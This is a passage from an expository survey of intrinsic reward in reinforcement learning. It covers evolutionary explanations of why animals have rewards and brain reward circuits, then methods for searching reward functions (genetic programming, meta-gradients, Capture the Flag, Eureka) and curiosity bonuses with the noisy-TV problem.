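In the populations with both evolution and learning, Ackley and Littman looked at the genes that affected how agents responded to food. In early generations, the genes that made agents evaluate being near food as good hardly varied across the population, while the genes for the starting action weights varied a lot. This suggests that selection was removing agents with the wrong goals and leaving the rest to learn the right behaviour. Later the pattern reversed. Agents were born approaching food, so they no longer had to learn to do it, and the evaluation genes could vary.

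Ackley and Littman took this as a case of the Baldwin effect, in which learning keeps a lineage alive long enough for mutations to make innate what each generation previously had to learn. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength. The effect depends on the right behaviour staying the same. If that behaviour keeps changing, an inherited habit can become useless, while an inherited liking for food still helps. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) describes a later simulation that combines learning with a simplified evolutionary process in changing conditions, where agents can't revisit and improve past choices.

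### Why eating is rewarding at all

Evolution favours animals that leave more descendants, but animals also enjoy other things, such as food. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, points out that an animal has too few offspring to learn from them. Suppose a pregnancy produces a surviving child 60 per cent of the time on one diet and 50 per cent on another. A woman who tries each diet for five pregnancies will see more children survive on the worse diet about a quarter of the time, and equal numbers about another quarter. By then she has had ten pregnancies, so it is too late to use what she has learned. Food gives much quicker feedback, and an inherited taste for the better diet draws on the experience of many ancestors.

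Robson compares this to the chess program Deep Blue, which scored positions partly by the pieces left on the board. Rewards also reduce how much has to be specified, since an animal that chooses between pairs of 20 foods would need 190 separate instructions to cover every pair, but only 20 ratings. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) shows that an animal with a suitable utility function, which here plays the part of internal reward, and a simple rule of thumb can adapt to gambles whose odds it has never met. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* (2003), Vromen objects that Robson's scenarios ignore relevant distinctions from other evolutionary theories, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

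In *Information, evolution and utility* (2006), Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whose argument Singh and colleagues quote, worked out when a taste for eating helps. They model an animal that faces a single decision, such as whether to eat something. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it eats and q if it doesn't. It gets a utility of 1 if it reproduces, plus y if it eats, whether or not it reproduces. The animal can't observe p and q directly, so it forms an estimate δ of p − q and eats whenever y + δ is greater than 0.

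The best value of y satisfies

𝔼[p − q | δ = −y] = 0.

The animal should be undecided exactly when eating and not eating are, on average, equally good for it. If it interprets its evidence correctly, this already happens at δ = 0, so the best y is 0 and the animal should care only about reproducing. If it misjudges such cases, another value of y does better.

In one of their examples, the animal knows p exactly, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. q is always 1/3, but the animal's impression of it is random and also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best y is then 1/3. An animal that cares only about reproducing succeeds 50 per cent of the time. One that also values eating at 1/3 succeeds 52.5 per cent of the time, and one that knew q would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time. Valuing eating therefore recovers a little under half of the success the animal loses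 by not knowing q.

Samuelson and Swinkels show that evolving better beliefs would not make such tastes unnecessary across many different situations if an animal has to use one rule for interpreting all its evidence. They defend this assumption by arguing that a mutation can easily make sex more or less attractive, but could hardly build in the knowledge that a random sexual encounter leads to a birth about 2 per cent of the time. Knowledge of nutrition would also be hard to build in, since even today's rudimentary understanding would fill thousands of pages.

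An act's reward should therefore depend on how the animal misjudges the act, as well as on how important the act is. Courtship needs no reward of its own if the animal likes sex and knows courtship leads to it. People have a very strong urge to blink, presumably because they seldom have good evidence that they shouldn't.

The best reward can depend on options the animal turns down. A hunter may have fairly good evidence that today's hunt is dangerous, but poor evidence that food will stay plentiful, since a famine can follow many good years. A very strong liking for meat would send him on dangerous hunts, and a weak one would let him pass up a steak in front of him. Samuelson and Swinkels show that he can do better with a moderate liking for meat and some discomfort at leaving a steak uneaten. They think this is why people find it easier to ignore cashews in the pantry than cashews on the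 table.

### A scale that moves

So far each food has had a fixed reward, but people get used to good fortune and compare themselves with their neighbours. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, explain this with two limits on the brain. Happiness has a minimum and a maximum, which we can call 0 and 1, and a person can't tell two options apart if the difference in expected happiness is too small.

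Suppose someone is choosing between two places to gather fruit. One yields 100 pieces on average and the other 95, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. If happiness rises evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 1,000 pieces, the two places differ by 0.005 in expected happiness. A person who can't detect differences below 0.01 will choose between them at random.

Now suppose happiness is 0 below 97.5 pieces and 1 above. The better place gives a happy result about 60 per cent of the time and the worse one about 40 per cent. The difference is now 0.2, which is easy to detect. Rayo and Becker prove that a single step like this is the best possible scale in their model. For a good choice and a slightly worse one, the difference in expected happiness is

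∫ V(y) [f(y | good) − f(y | worse)] dy,

where V(y) is the happiness from a harvest of y, and f gives the probability density of each harvest under each choice. To make this as large as possible, V should be 1 wherever the good choice makes the harvest more likely, and 0 everywhere else. Without the limit on sensitivity, any scale on which more fruit brings more happiness would lead to the best choice.

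A fixed step stops working when conditions change. If the two places start to yield 200 and 195 pieces, both harvests almost always exceed 97.5 and the person can once again no longer tell the places apart, so the step has to move to 197.5. In the multi-period version of the model, the step moves to the harvest the person should expect given everything known so far. The person's own past harvests raise this expectation, which produces habituation. Neighbours' current harvests also raise it, which produces envy. The model also predicts that people get used to their neighbours' success, so a neighbour's permanent improvement hurts less over time. Happiness goes up and down but keeps returning to its long-run average.

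If people foresaw all this, they might see little point in working for a better future. *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) argues that this could be why people routinely expect more satisfaction from their choices than they get. An exaggerated forecast maintains the incentive that habituation would otherwise weaken.

Rachit Dubey, Tom Griffiths and Peter Dayan tested habituation and comparison in reinforcement learning agents in *The pursuit of happiness* (2022). Their agents' internal reward depended on the task reward and on how it compared with what the agent had come to expect and with a standard the agent aspired to. In a wide range of environments, these agents learned faster and earned more task reward than agents given only the task reward, although their internal reward, which stood for happiness, was lower. They did worse when the comparisons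 grew too strong or when there were many similar options.

The benefit in these simulations came mainly from exploration, because a dissatisfied agent keeps trying other things. In Rayo and Becker's explanation, a relative scale makes small differences easier to perceive. Both explanations could be true of people, but neither model shows which, if either, accounts for human habituation.

### Sugar and contraception

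Selection adjusts rewards to the conditions in which ancestors lived. A reward can outlast those conditions, and biologists call the result evolutionary mismatch. Our ancestors found sweetness in ripe fruit and honey, which were good sources of energy and hard to get in large amounts. People find sugar just as pleasant now that it is easy to buy, and saccharin is rewarding too, as the experiments with rats showed.

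Contraception is an even clearer case because it separates sex from reproduction, the outcome that made sex rewarding. A creature that fully understood the world and valued only descendants would rarely use it. In a 2012 study, Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson found that smaller families led to fewer descendants in the long run, even though children from these families did better at school and had higher incomes and social positions. They used records of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, and all their descendants.

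Selection has had little time to respond to the contraceptive pill, which has been on sale since 1960. In the forager example, a 10 per cent advantage took 100 generations to spread through most of the population, which would be about 2,500 years for people.

Mismatch is easy to overuse as an explanation. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that being tempted by cashews on the table would be useful even in the environment where the temptation evolved. They also suggest that moths have a utility for flying towards light, but high-speed filming by Samuel Fabian and colleagues, published in 2024, points to a reflex that doesn't involve reward. Flying insects tilt their backs towards the brightest part of their surroundings, which keeps them level under the sky and traps them in loops around a lamp.

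### Reward circuits in the brain

Some researchers think that evolved rewards account for much of what is innate in human motivation. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, which includes the cortex and by his estimate makes up about 96 per cent of the brain's volume, learns almost everything from scratch. The smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inherited circuits that guide this learning with rewards and other signals. In 2016, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording that evolution equips the brain with many different objectives to learn from. Marblestone discussed Byrnes's theory approvingly in a December 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

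The best evidence concerns bodily needs. Robson notes that electrical stimulation of one part of the hypothalamus makes animals eat, while stimulation of another part stops them. In 2015 Nicholas Betley, Scott Sternson and colleagues switched on hunger neurons in the hypothalamus of mice, and the mice learned to avoid flavours and places paired with the neurons' activity. This is close to Hull's idea that hunger is unpleasant and that animals learn from relieving it, but here the experimenters could identify the cells responsible.

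Marblestone also cites surveys of cell types. In 2023, Kimberly Siletti and colleagues examined more than three million cell nuclei from three human brains and found a great diversity of neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain. We would expect this if those regions contain many separate inherited circuits, while the cortex repeats a more uniform design for learning. But the brainstem also controls breathing, posture and eye movements, so the diversity doesn't show how many of the circuits produce rewards.

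The claim that the cortex starts almost blank is more controversial. Elizabeth Spelke and other developmental psychologists have argued that infants inherit knowledge of objects, numbers and other people. If they are right, evolution shaped what people believe as well as what they want. There is also evidence that the cortex takes part in evaluation. In an experiment Robson describes, volunteers drew cards from four decks, two of which lost money in the long run. Healthy volunteers began to avoid the bad decks before they could say why, while people with damage to a region at the front of the cortex kept choosing them even after they understood the problem. This result is compatible with Byrnes's theory, because the volunteers had to learn which decks were bad. The damage could have affected the learned value function and not the primary reward.

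Social motives are harder to explain. A gene can help build a circuit that responds to sweetness, but not one that responds directly to friendship or a good reputation, since each person learns what these are. Byrnes suggests that inherited circuits respond when a person imagines someone else's feelings, and produce a reward that depends on both people's states. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and nobody has yet identified a complete set of such circuits.

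### Fitness is not a reward

One could object to describing evolution as the designer of an agent that learns from reward, because no animal ever receives its fitness as a signal and selection changes populations, not individuals. Belikov (2026) observes in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that nature doesn't define a reward function for organisms.

The first part of the objection is correct, and it is the reason for distinguishing fitness from internal reward. The economists who call nature a "principal" that designs an "agent" present this as a metaphor, and Rayo and Becker restate part of their argument without it. If brains capable of more extreme happiness take more resources to grow, descendants that make better use of the existing range of happiness will have an advantage.

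The second part is more serious, because treating fitness as an objective assumes there is something selection reliably increases. Samuelson and Swinkels can assume this because an animal's success in their model doesn't depend on what other animals do, and because small improvements in its utilities eventually lead to the best ones. In other cases, the best reward depends on which rewards other animals have. For example, a strong liking for an uncrowded valley is useful only while few others share it. The optimal reward problem scores one agent's life at a time, so it leaves out this dependence unless the environment includes the other agents and their rewards.

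Counting an animal's own offspring can also give the wrong answer about which rewards will spread. Suppose a bird finds it rewarding to feed her sister's chicks, and as a result she loses one chick of her own but saves three of her sister's. A niece or nephew is half as likely as her own chick to carry a particular rare gene of hers by descent, so the three she saves carry as many copies, on average, as one and a half of her own chicks would. The gene for this reward can spread even though birds that have it raise fewer chicks themselves.

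Not every inherited reward has a use. In the later generations of Ackley and Littman's simulation, agents approached food from birth, and their evaluations of food varied widely. Someone who examined only the agents' evaluation networks could easily conclude that many of them had evolved to be indifferent to food.

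## Methods for searching for a reward function

Natural selection could test reward functions on countless animals over millions of years, but programmers can run far fewer trials. Barto and colleagues could test 54,000 reward functions in the boxes experiment only because the problem was so small. Later methods differ mainly in how the outer search, which changes the reward function, selects the next one to try.

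### Breeding programs

Genetic programming applies selection to small computer programs. A search for the forager's reward might start with a few hundred random formulas that use what the forager can sense. Each formula serves as the reward for some foragers, and the formulas whose foragers eat the most berries survive. The search then makes new formulas by altering part of a survivor (changing 0.1 to 0.3, for example) or by splicing two survivors together.

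*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) tried this on the hungry-thirsty grid. Given only hunger and thirst as inputs, the program found a better reward function than exhaustive search had, because it could use values between those on the original list. When Niekum added the agent's position as an input, the search lagged for about ten generations and then found a slightly better reward function. Including position in a table would have required 144 numbers instead of 4, but a formula can use position without a separate value for each cell. Adding up to four inputs of pure noise slowed progress only a little.

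According to *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010), searching for a reward function might be particularly useful when the environment varies from one agent to the next, when it changes over time, or when agents have short lifetimes. In all three cases, an agent may run out of time before it learns the best policy from the designer's own reward.

The method takes a lot of computation because testing each formula requires running whole lifetimes. Each test produces only a score, which doesn't show which part of the formula to change.

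### Following the slope

If fitness changes smoothly with the numbers in a reward function, a program can calculate whether to raise or lower each number to improve fitness. In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) ran one agent for its whole life, then worked backwards from the last step to calculate how a slightly higher reward in each situation would have changed the agent's values, and through them its choices and fitness. They then adjusted the rewards and started a new life. On the hungry-thirsty grid, this took more than 100 rounds but only minutes of computing, and the result was almost as good as the best reward from exhaustive search. If an agent never ate, its life provided no gradient, so the program changed the reward at random.

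Dabney and Barto also tested a shortcut, using the optimal value function as the reward. It did no better than random negative rewards, apparently because the agent found a loop of high-reward states and never went to the goal. The forager would have the same problem. The cell below the bush has a value of 1, so a forager that received values as rewards could get 1 per step by staying there, whereas eating would end the trip. Rewarding the *change* in value, as potential-based shaping does, worked well.

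Both of these searches need a series of lives. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, improve the reward during a single life. Their agent plans a few steps ahead, scores each available action by the internal reward it expects, and usually picks an action with a high score. The internal reward depends on a list of parameters η (eta), such as the weights on eating and on visiting neglected places. After each action a, the agent makes two updates:

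z ← βz + ∇ log μ(a)

η ← η + αrz

Here μ(a) is the probability with which the agent chose a, and ∇ log μ(a) is the change in η that would most increase that probability. The trace z is a fading record of which changes to the reward would have made the agent's recent actions more likely, and β sets how quickly it fades. r comes from the designer's objective. If the bird has just eaten a worm, r is 1 and the internal reward changes to make the actions that led there more likely. Otherwise, r is 0 and the internal reward stays the same.

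The computation per step grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. But Sorg and colleagues chose the best α and β separately for each planning depth, which an agent with only one lifetime couldn't do.

They tested the method on the bird's three-by-three grid, in a version where the bird can see the worm. A bird that planned six steps ahead gained nothing, since it could already reach the best result with the designer's reward. Birds that planned fewer steps ahead improved steadily over 5,000 steps. With a separate reward for every action in every situation, birds at all planning depths approached the best possible performance. A reward based on a few weights for how recently the bird had visited each place worked faster for birds that planned three to five steps ahead, but birds with shorter plans never reached the best performance with it.

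Sorg and colleagues also proved that a full table of rewards can produce any behaviour, however wrong the agent's model is. In one experiment the bird's model left out the walls. Learning took more than ten times as long, but birds at every planning depth eventually performed as well as possible, and those that ignored the model learned fastest. A bird that doesn't plan chooses the action with the highest immediate reward, so its reward table is a list of preferences among actions, that is, a policy. A search over such tables can therefore succeed without finding anything we would ordinarily call a goal.

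### Differentiating through learning

In that method, the agent planned its actions and learned only its model and the reward. Most modern agents instead adjust the weights of a neural network that picks their actions. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended the gradient approach to these agents. The agent learns from the designer's reward plus a bonus computed by a second neural network.

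Let θ (theta) be the weights of the policy and η the weights of the bonus. D is the total reward the designer can expect, and B is the same total with the bonus added. Each round has two updates:

θ′ = θ + α ∂B/∂θ

η′ = η + β (∂D/∂θ′)(∂θ′/∂η)

One method for learning a reward bonus alternates between two steps. In the first, the agent learns from the designer's reward combined with the bonus, which gives it new parameters θ′. In the second, the method adjusts the bonus's parameters η so that the first step would have served the designer better. The gradient for this adjustment includes the factor ∂θ′/∂η, which measures how a change in the bonus would have altered what the agent just learned. Researchers call this gradient a meta-gradient because it is taken through another learning step.

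Suppose a forager makes a single move. Going north leads to a berry worth 1 to the designer, and going south leads to nothing. The policy has one weight θ, which starts at 0 and gives each move a probability of 0.5. Raising θ makes north more likely. The bonus for going north is η, also 0 at first. The forager goes north, and with α = 0.1 the standard learning rule gives

θ′ = 0 + 0.1 × (1 + η) × 0.5 = 0.05 + 0.05η.

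Each unit of bonus would therefore have added 0.05 to θ′, and near this point each unit of θ′ adds about 0.25 berries to the expected total. The slope for η is the product of the two, 0.0125. Because the slope is positive, the second update raises the bonus, and the forager will learn faster the next time it goes north.

Strictly, the second update requires a new episode with the updated policy. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by reusing the old episode and reweighting each action by how likely the new policy would have been to take it.

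They compared agents with and without the learned bonus on 15 Atari video games, training each for 50 million steps. The bonus improved the score on all 15, by more than ten per cent on nine. However, they tried 24 combinations of settings for the bonus on each game and reported the best, while the ordinary agents kept their default settings, so tuning may account for part of the gain. In five simulated walking and running tasks, where they didn't tune the settings for each task and the designer's reward arrived only every 20 steps, the bonus helped in four and hurt in one. They also trained agents on the bonus alone. These agents learned to run without ever receiving the designer's reward themselves, and they did about as well as agents trained on the mixture in three tasks, better in one and worse in one.

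### Rewards learned over many lives

The Atari bonus was learned together with one agent on one game. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) returned to the original optimal reward problem, in which each agent starts from scratch and inherits only the reward. Their reward comes from a neural network with a memory of the agent's whole life. A life can include thousands of learning updates, which is too many to differentiate through, so they differentiated through five and used a learned estimate for the rest of the life.

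In one experiment, a five-by-five room contained three objects. Object A was worth anything from −1 to 1, B was worth 0 or less, and C was worth 0 or more, and the exact values changed from one agent to the next. Each agent had 50 attempts, each ending when it reached an object. The learned reward led new agents to try A and C in the first two attempts, then go to whichever was better, and to avoid B throughout. In another experiment, the values of A and C swapped every 250 attempts. The learned reward turned negative a few attempts before each swap, which weakened the agent's preference for the object that was currently better and helped it switch.

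In a third experiment, agents had to find a hidden goal somewhere in four rooms. The learned reward encouraged them to visit new places until they found the goal, and then to go straight back to it every time, although nobody had programmed it to reward novelty. A standard novelty bonus kept encouraging exploration after it was no longer useful. The learned reward needs memory to switch from encouraging exploration to encouraging a direct return, and agents did much worse when Zheng and colleagues made the reward depend only on the present moment. The reward therefore keeps track of some information about the world that the agent would otherwise have to track itself.

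Training took a lot of experience for such small worlds. The program ran 64 lives in parallel and updated the reward 200,000 times, with five short bursts of experience before each update. For the four rooms, this comes to about 500 million steps, or more than 25,000 full lives of 20,000 steps.

Zheng and colleagues learned a reward that other kinds of agents could use. It still worked for agents whose controls were reversed, so that "left" moved them right, and for agents that could also move diagonally. It even helped Q-learning agents, although they had developed it with agents that learn in a different way. They compared it with two methods that transfer a policy instead of a reward. Agents given a policy did well from the first attempt, and one of the two methods, RL², beat the learned reward when nothing had changed. Both methods did badly when the controls were reversed, because a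 policy specifies which actions to take. The learned reward avoided this problem because it depended only on what happened in the room.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the computation that meta-gradients require by learning only how much weight to give a ready-made curiosity bonus in each state. The weight rises where a large bonus tends to come before a large amount of task reward. In small grid worlds where rewards are rare, agents learned faster with this method than with a fixed weight. However, the correlation can be misleading, because a state may come before success without curiosity having contributed to it. The correlation also provides no guidance before the agent finds its first reward, when exploration matters most.

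### Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used a simpler kind of reward search to train agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry off each other's flags, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each player takes 4,500 actions in a game. Agents whose only reward came from the game's result learned nothing.

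Jaderberg and colleagues gave each agent an internal reward for each of 13 events, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or seeing a teammate score. Thirty agents trained together, each with its own values for these rewards. In the inner search, each agent learned from its rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning, while the outer search selected agents for winning matches. From time to time, the program compared two agents' match records and replaced the worse agent's neural network, 13 values and other settings with copies of the better one's. It then occasionally raised or lowered a copied value by 20 per cent. Unlike animals, these agents inherited what their predecessors had learned as well as their rewards.

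Each agent played about 450,000 games, which would take four years at normal speed. In a tournament on unfamiliar maps, teams of two people captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. Two professional game testers later practised against a pair of agents for twelve hours and won only a quarter of their games when the maps kept changing, but they found a reliable way to win on one fixed map.

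The agents also had a new kind of memory, so their success isn't due only to the rewards. A better test compares two versions without this memory that differed only in their rewards. In a variant of the game with no opponents, which neither version had trained on, agents rewarded with the game's standard points collected 14 flags per match, and agents with evolved rewards collected 23. Adding the new memory to the evolved rewards raised the number to 37.

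Before the search, people picked the 13 events and decided whether each was good or bad. The search set only the sizes of the rewards and penalties. It raised or lowered each number by 20 per cent, which never changes the sign, so no agent could have discovered that letting an opponent tag it was sometimes worthwhile.

### Rewards written as code

In 2023 Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues released Eureka, which uses a language model for the outer search. GPT-4 received a description of a robot task and the source code of the simulator, and wrote 16 reward functions as computer programs. Eureka trained a simulated robot with each one, scored the robots on the task and reported the results to GPT-4, including how each term of the reward had changed during training. GPT-4 then wrote a new batch. After five rounds, or 80 training runs, the best reward beat one written by human experts on 83 per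 cent of 29 tasks.

Eighty candidates is far fewer than 54,000, even though robot hands are much more complicated than boxes on a grid. The language model starts with a large advantage because it was trained on what people write about robots. It can propose rewarding a hand for staying close to the object it is turning, whereas a genetic program has to find that idea by chance. This advantage also makes Eureka poor evidence about how rewards could arise without people who already know what helps.

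Later systems changed how this loop generates rewards and how it judges them. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* chooses a reward's terms and their weights separately. It compares the language model's drafts with one another to remove doubtful terms before any simulation, and it tunes the weights with a statistical search. REvolve, which Rishi Hazra and colleagues presented in 2025, replaces the task score with human judgements. For instance, people watch two simulated drivers and say which drives better, and the system keeps the rewards that produced the preferred driving. This suits tasks where nobody can write down a good score, but people have to watch the results of every round.

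*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to search for a reward for doing mathematics. The program builds up a theory by combining definitions, making conjectures and sending them to an automatic prover. For example, it can turn "x times z equals y" into "there is a z such that x times z equals y", which means that x divides y. Most combinations are dull, so the program needs a way to measure which are interesting enough to pursue.

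The measure is a short Python function that scores a new concept given the theory so far. A language model rewrites the best functions in several separate populations and occasionally extracts useful pieces into a library for later functions to use. A function's fitness is the number of concepts the program rediscovers from a fixed list of well-known ones when that function guides it. The evolved functions did notably better than earlier hand-written measures in elementary number theory and in finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements.

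It is less clear that the functions measure interestingness. Success at rediscovering divisibility is some evidence of good mathematical taste, but the list contains only ideas that mathematicians have already found interesting. A function could do well by favouring the kinds of concept that appear in textbooks and still miss a valuable new one.

### Searching for the whole learning rule

A reward affects an agent only through what the agent learns from it. This suggests searching directly for the rule that updates the agent, instead of for a reward. Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues, in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, used meta-gradients to find an objective for the agent's learning, in place of a standard one such as Q-learning's. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, asked whether a search could find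 replacements even for value functions. They developed their rule in toy environments, and agents trained with it also learned to play Atari games.

In 2025 Oh and another group of colleagues published a much stronger rule in *Nature*. A neural network takes an agent's experience as input and determines how to update both the agent's policy and a set of predictions whose meaning the designers leave open. A meta-gradient adjusts this network across many agents and environments. The resulting rule beat all existing ones on the standard set of Atari games, and it beat several leading algorithms on benchmarks that were not used to discover it.

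If such a learning rule is flexible enough, it can change the agent in any way that a learned reward could. Reward search then looks like a special case, and there may be little reason to keep it separate based on performance alone. But a learning rule is tied to a kind of learner. Zheng and colleagues could take their reward from one kind of agent and give it to a Q-learner, whereas a complete learning rule would replace Q-learning altogether. A separate reward is also easier to inspect, at least when it consists of 13 numbers. The discovered rules still take the environment's reward as an input, so they change how an agent learns from a reward but leave open where that reward comes from.

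### Cost, transfer and readability

| Method | Cost in the experiments | What the search produces |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic programming | Many whole lives for each generation | A formula |
| Online gradient | One life, plus tuning | Weights or a table |
| Meta-gradient on one task | Up to 50 million steps per run | A neural network |
| Meta-gradient over many lives | About 500 million steps for four small rooms | A neural network with memory |
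| Capture the Flag | 30 agents with 2 billion steps each | 13 numbers |
| Eureka | 80 training runs per search | Program code |

These totals aren't directly comparable, since a step in Quake takes far more computing than a step on a grid. They still show that a search that needs little practice usually relies on something people supplied in advance, such as a short list of features or a language model trained on human writing. The neural network with memory started with the fewest hints and needed an enormous amount of practice for its size.

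There is little evidence on transfer. Niekum hoped that evolved rewards would carry over to new tasks but didn't test it. Zheng and colleagues tested transfer only to new kinds of agent in the same small rooms. Their success with Q-learning is compatible with Booth and colleagues' finding that changing one setting of the agent can scramble the ranking of rewards, because a reward can help a new agent without being the best one for it.

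People can read a reward function without necessarily being able to judge it. Anyone can see what the 13 numbers in Capture the Flag refer to, and a programmer can follow Eureka's code. But many of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study didn't foresee what an agent would do with the rewards they had written for the hungry-thirsty task.

### Who supplies the score

Each of these searches needs a way to compare reward functions. The agents' own reward totals can't be used for this, so the score has to come from outside the rewards being compared. In each case a person chose that score: steps without hunger, worms, Atari points, matches won, a robot's task score, or a list of mathematical concepts. Sorg and colleagues explicitly treat the designer's objective as a fixed part of the problem.

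A program could also search for the outer score, but it would then need another score to compare the candidates. However many levels are added, the score at the top still has to be chosen. REvolve uses human preferences at the top level instead of a formula.

Natural selection avoids the regress because it works without a score. Ackley and Littman's simulation also worked without one, but they still had to decide what gave an agent energy and how much energy it needed to reproduce.

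## Curiosity and novelty bonuses

Many programmers write an intrinsic reward by hand instead of searching for one. The usual choice is an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for experience that is novel, surprising or informative. The agent learns from the sum

reward = task reward + β × bonus,

where β sets the weight of the bonus. As Barto recounts, Sutton wrote about an "exploration bonus" in 1991, the year in which Schmidhuber published his first programs for curiosity.

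Bonuses matter most when task rewards are rare. A forager that moves at random on a three-by-three grid soon reaches the bush. But if the first reward is hundreds of correct moves away, an agent moving at random almost never reaches it and so has nothing to learn from.

### Counting visits

The simplest novelty bonus is β/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited a state and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 0.1, the forager gets 0.1 for its first visit to a cell, 0.05 for its fourth and 0.01 for its hundredth. The bonus shrinks at the same rate as the error in an average of N noisy observations, so it follows how uncertain the agent should still be.

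Counting fails in large worlds. The same video game screen seldom appears twice, so nearly every count is 0 and everything looks equally new. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They used a density model, a program that estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability it gives a screen just before learning from it, and ρ′ the probability just after. If the model were simply counting, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of screens. Solving these two equations gives

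N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

Suppose the density model assigns a screen the agent has never seen a probability of 0.02 before updating on it and 0.03 after. The screen's pseudo-count is 0.02 × 0.97 / 0.01 = 1.94, so the agent treats the screen as if it had appeared about twice, because it resembles earlier screens.

Bellemare and colleagues tested this on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost 0 at the first crossing and grew with later ones, even though the cars were in different positions each time. But the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, and their ratio between common and rare events was also wrong. The density model determines which screens count as similar, and the method includes no rule for choosing one. With a model that compares pixels, a new background colour might produce a large bonus and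 a small key almost none.

### Novelty and surprise

*Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) complains that researchers use "novelty" and "surprise" interchangeably. Something is novel if nothing in memory matches it, and surprising if it violates an expectation. If the forager finds its usual bush bare, the cell is surprising but not novel. Neuroscientists sometimes interrupt a series of tones with a cow's moo and call the brain's response a reaction to "novelty", but the moo is only surprising, because the volunteers have all heard a cow before. Novelty without surprise is rarer, because an animal that meets something novel was usually expecting something else.

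People seem to use novelty and surprise differently. *Novelty is not surprise* reports an experiment in which novelty drove volunteers to explore, while surprise affected how quickly they changed their beliefs.

A bonus for surprise needs a forward model f, which predicts the next observation x′ from the current observation x and the action a. The bonus is the squared prediction error:

bonus = ‖f(x, a) − x′‖²

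Suppose a switch always turns on a lamp, and an agent predicts the result of each press, with 1 meaning "lit". Its bonus is the squared prediction error. The agent first predicts 0, and each press moves its prediction halfway to 1. Its first three predictions are 0, 0.5 and 0.75, so the bonuses are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, and the agent soon has little reason to press the switch again.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this bonus alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents predicted a compressed summary of the next screen, because errors on raw pixels mostly reflect irrelevant details. Although they never received the score, agents using one kind of summary outscored a random player in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the agent learned to keep the ball in play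 because losing replaced the complicated patterns of a broken wall with the full wall, which it could already predict. When curious agents played both sides of Pong, their rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator.

Burda and colleagues suggest that seeking novelty tends to raise the score in games partly because designers deliberately keep showing players new things. In a few games where this wasn't so, curious agents did worse than agents that acted at random.

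### The noisy television

Prediction error is a poor measure of curiosity when part of the world is random. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) shows this with a 30-by-30 grid. The agent can learn to predict everything in the left half, but each visit to the right half shows 200 pixels that are black or white at random. The best possible prediction there is 0.5 for every pixel, which is a distance of √(200 × 0.5²), or about 7.07, from the actual picture, however long the agent trains. An agent that maximizes prediction error therefore ends up in the right half.

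Burda and colleagues built a literal version of this problem, a maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 in the room furthest from the start. Agents without a curiosity bonus never found the reward, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. Then they added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning became drastically slower, but with a reward to find, some agents did eventually reach the goal consistently.

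*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) had proposed a remedy in which the agent predicts only those changes that it could cause or that could affect it. Such an agent can ignore a television across the room that it cannot control. But as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out, the remedy fails if the agent holds the remote control, because its own actions then cause the unpredictable pictures.

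This can happen even in a deterministic world, because a forward model that is too small or lacks necessary information will keep making errors that more training can't remove.

### Rewards for learning something

Schmidhuber saw the problem in 1991 and proposed a reward for improvement:

learning progress = error before learning − error after learning

For the lamp, this gives rewards of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, then 0.1875, and so on towards 0. Their total can't exceed 1, the size of the first error, and the agent loses interest as it runs out of things to learn. Suppose the agent then watches a fair coin and predicts 0.5 for heads. Its squared error is 0.25 both before and after each flip, so it gets no reward and loses interest because there was never anything to learn.

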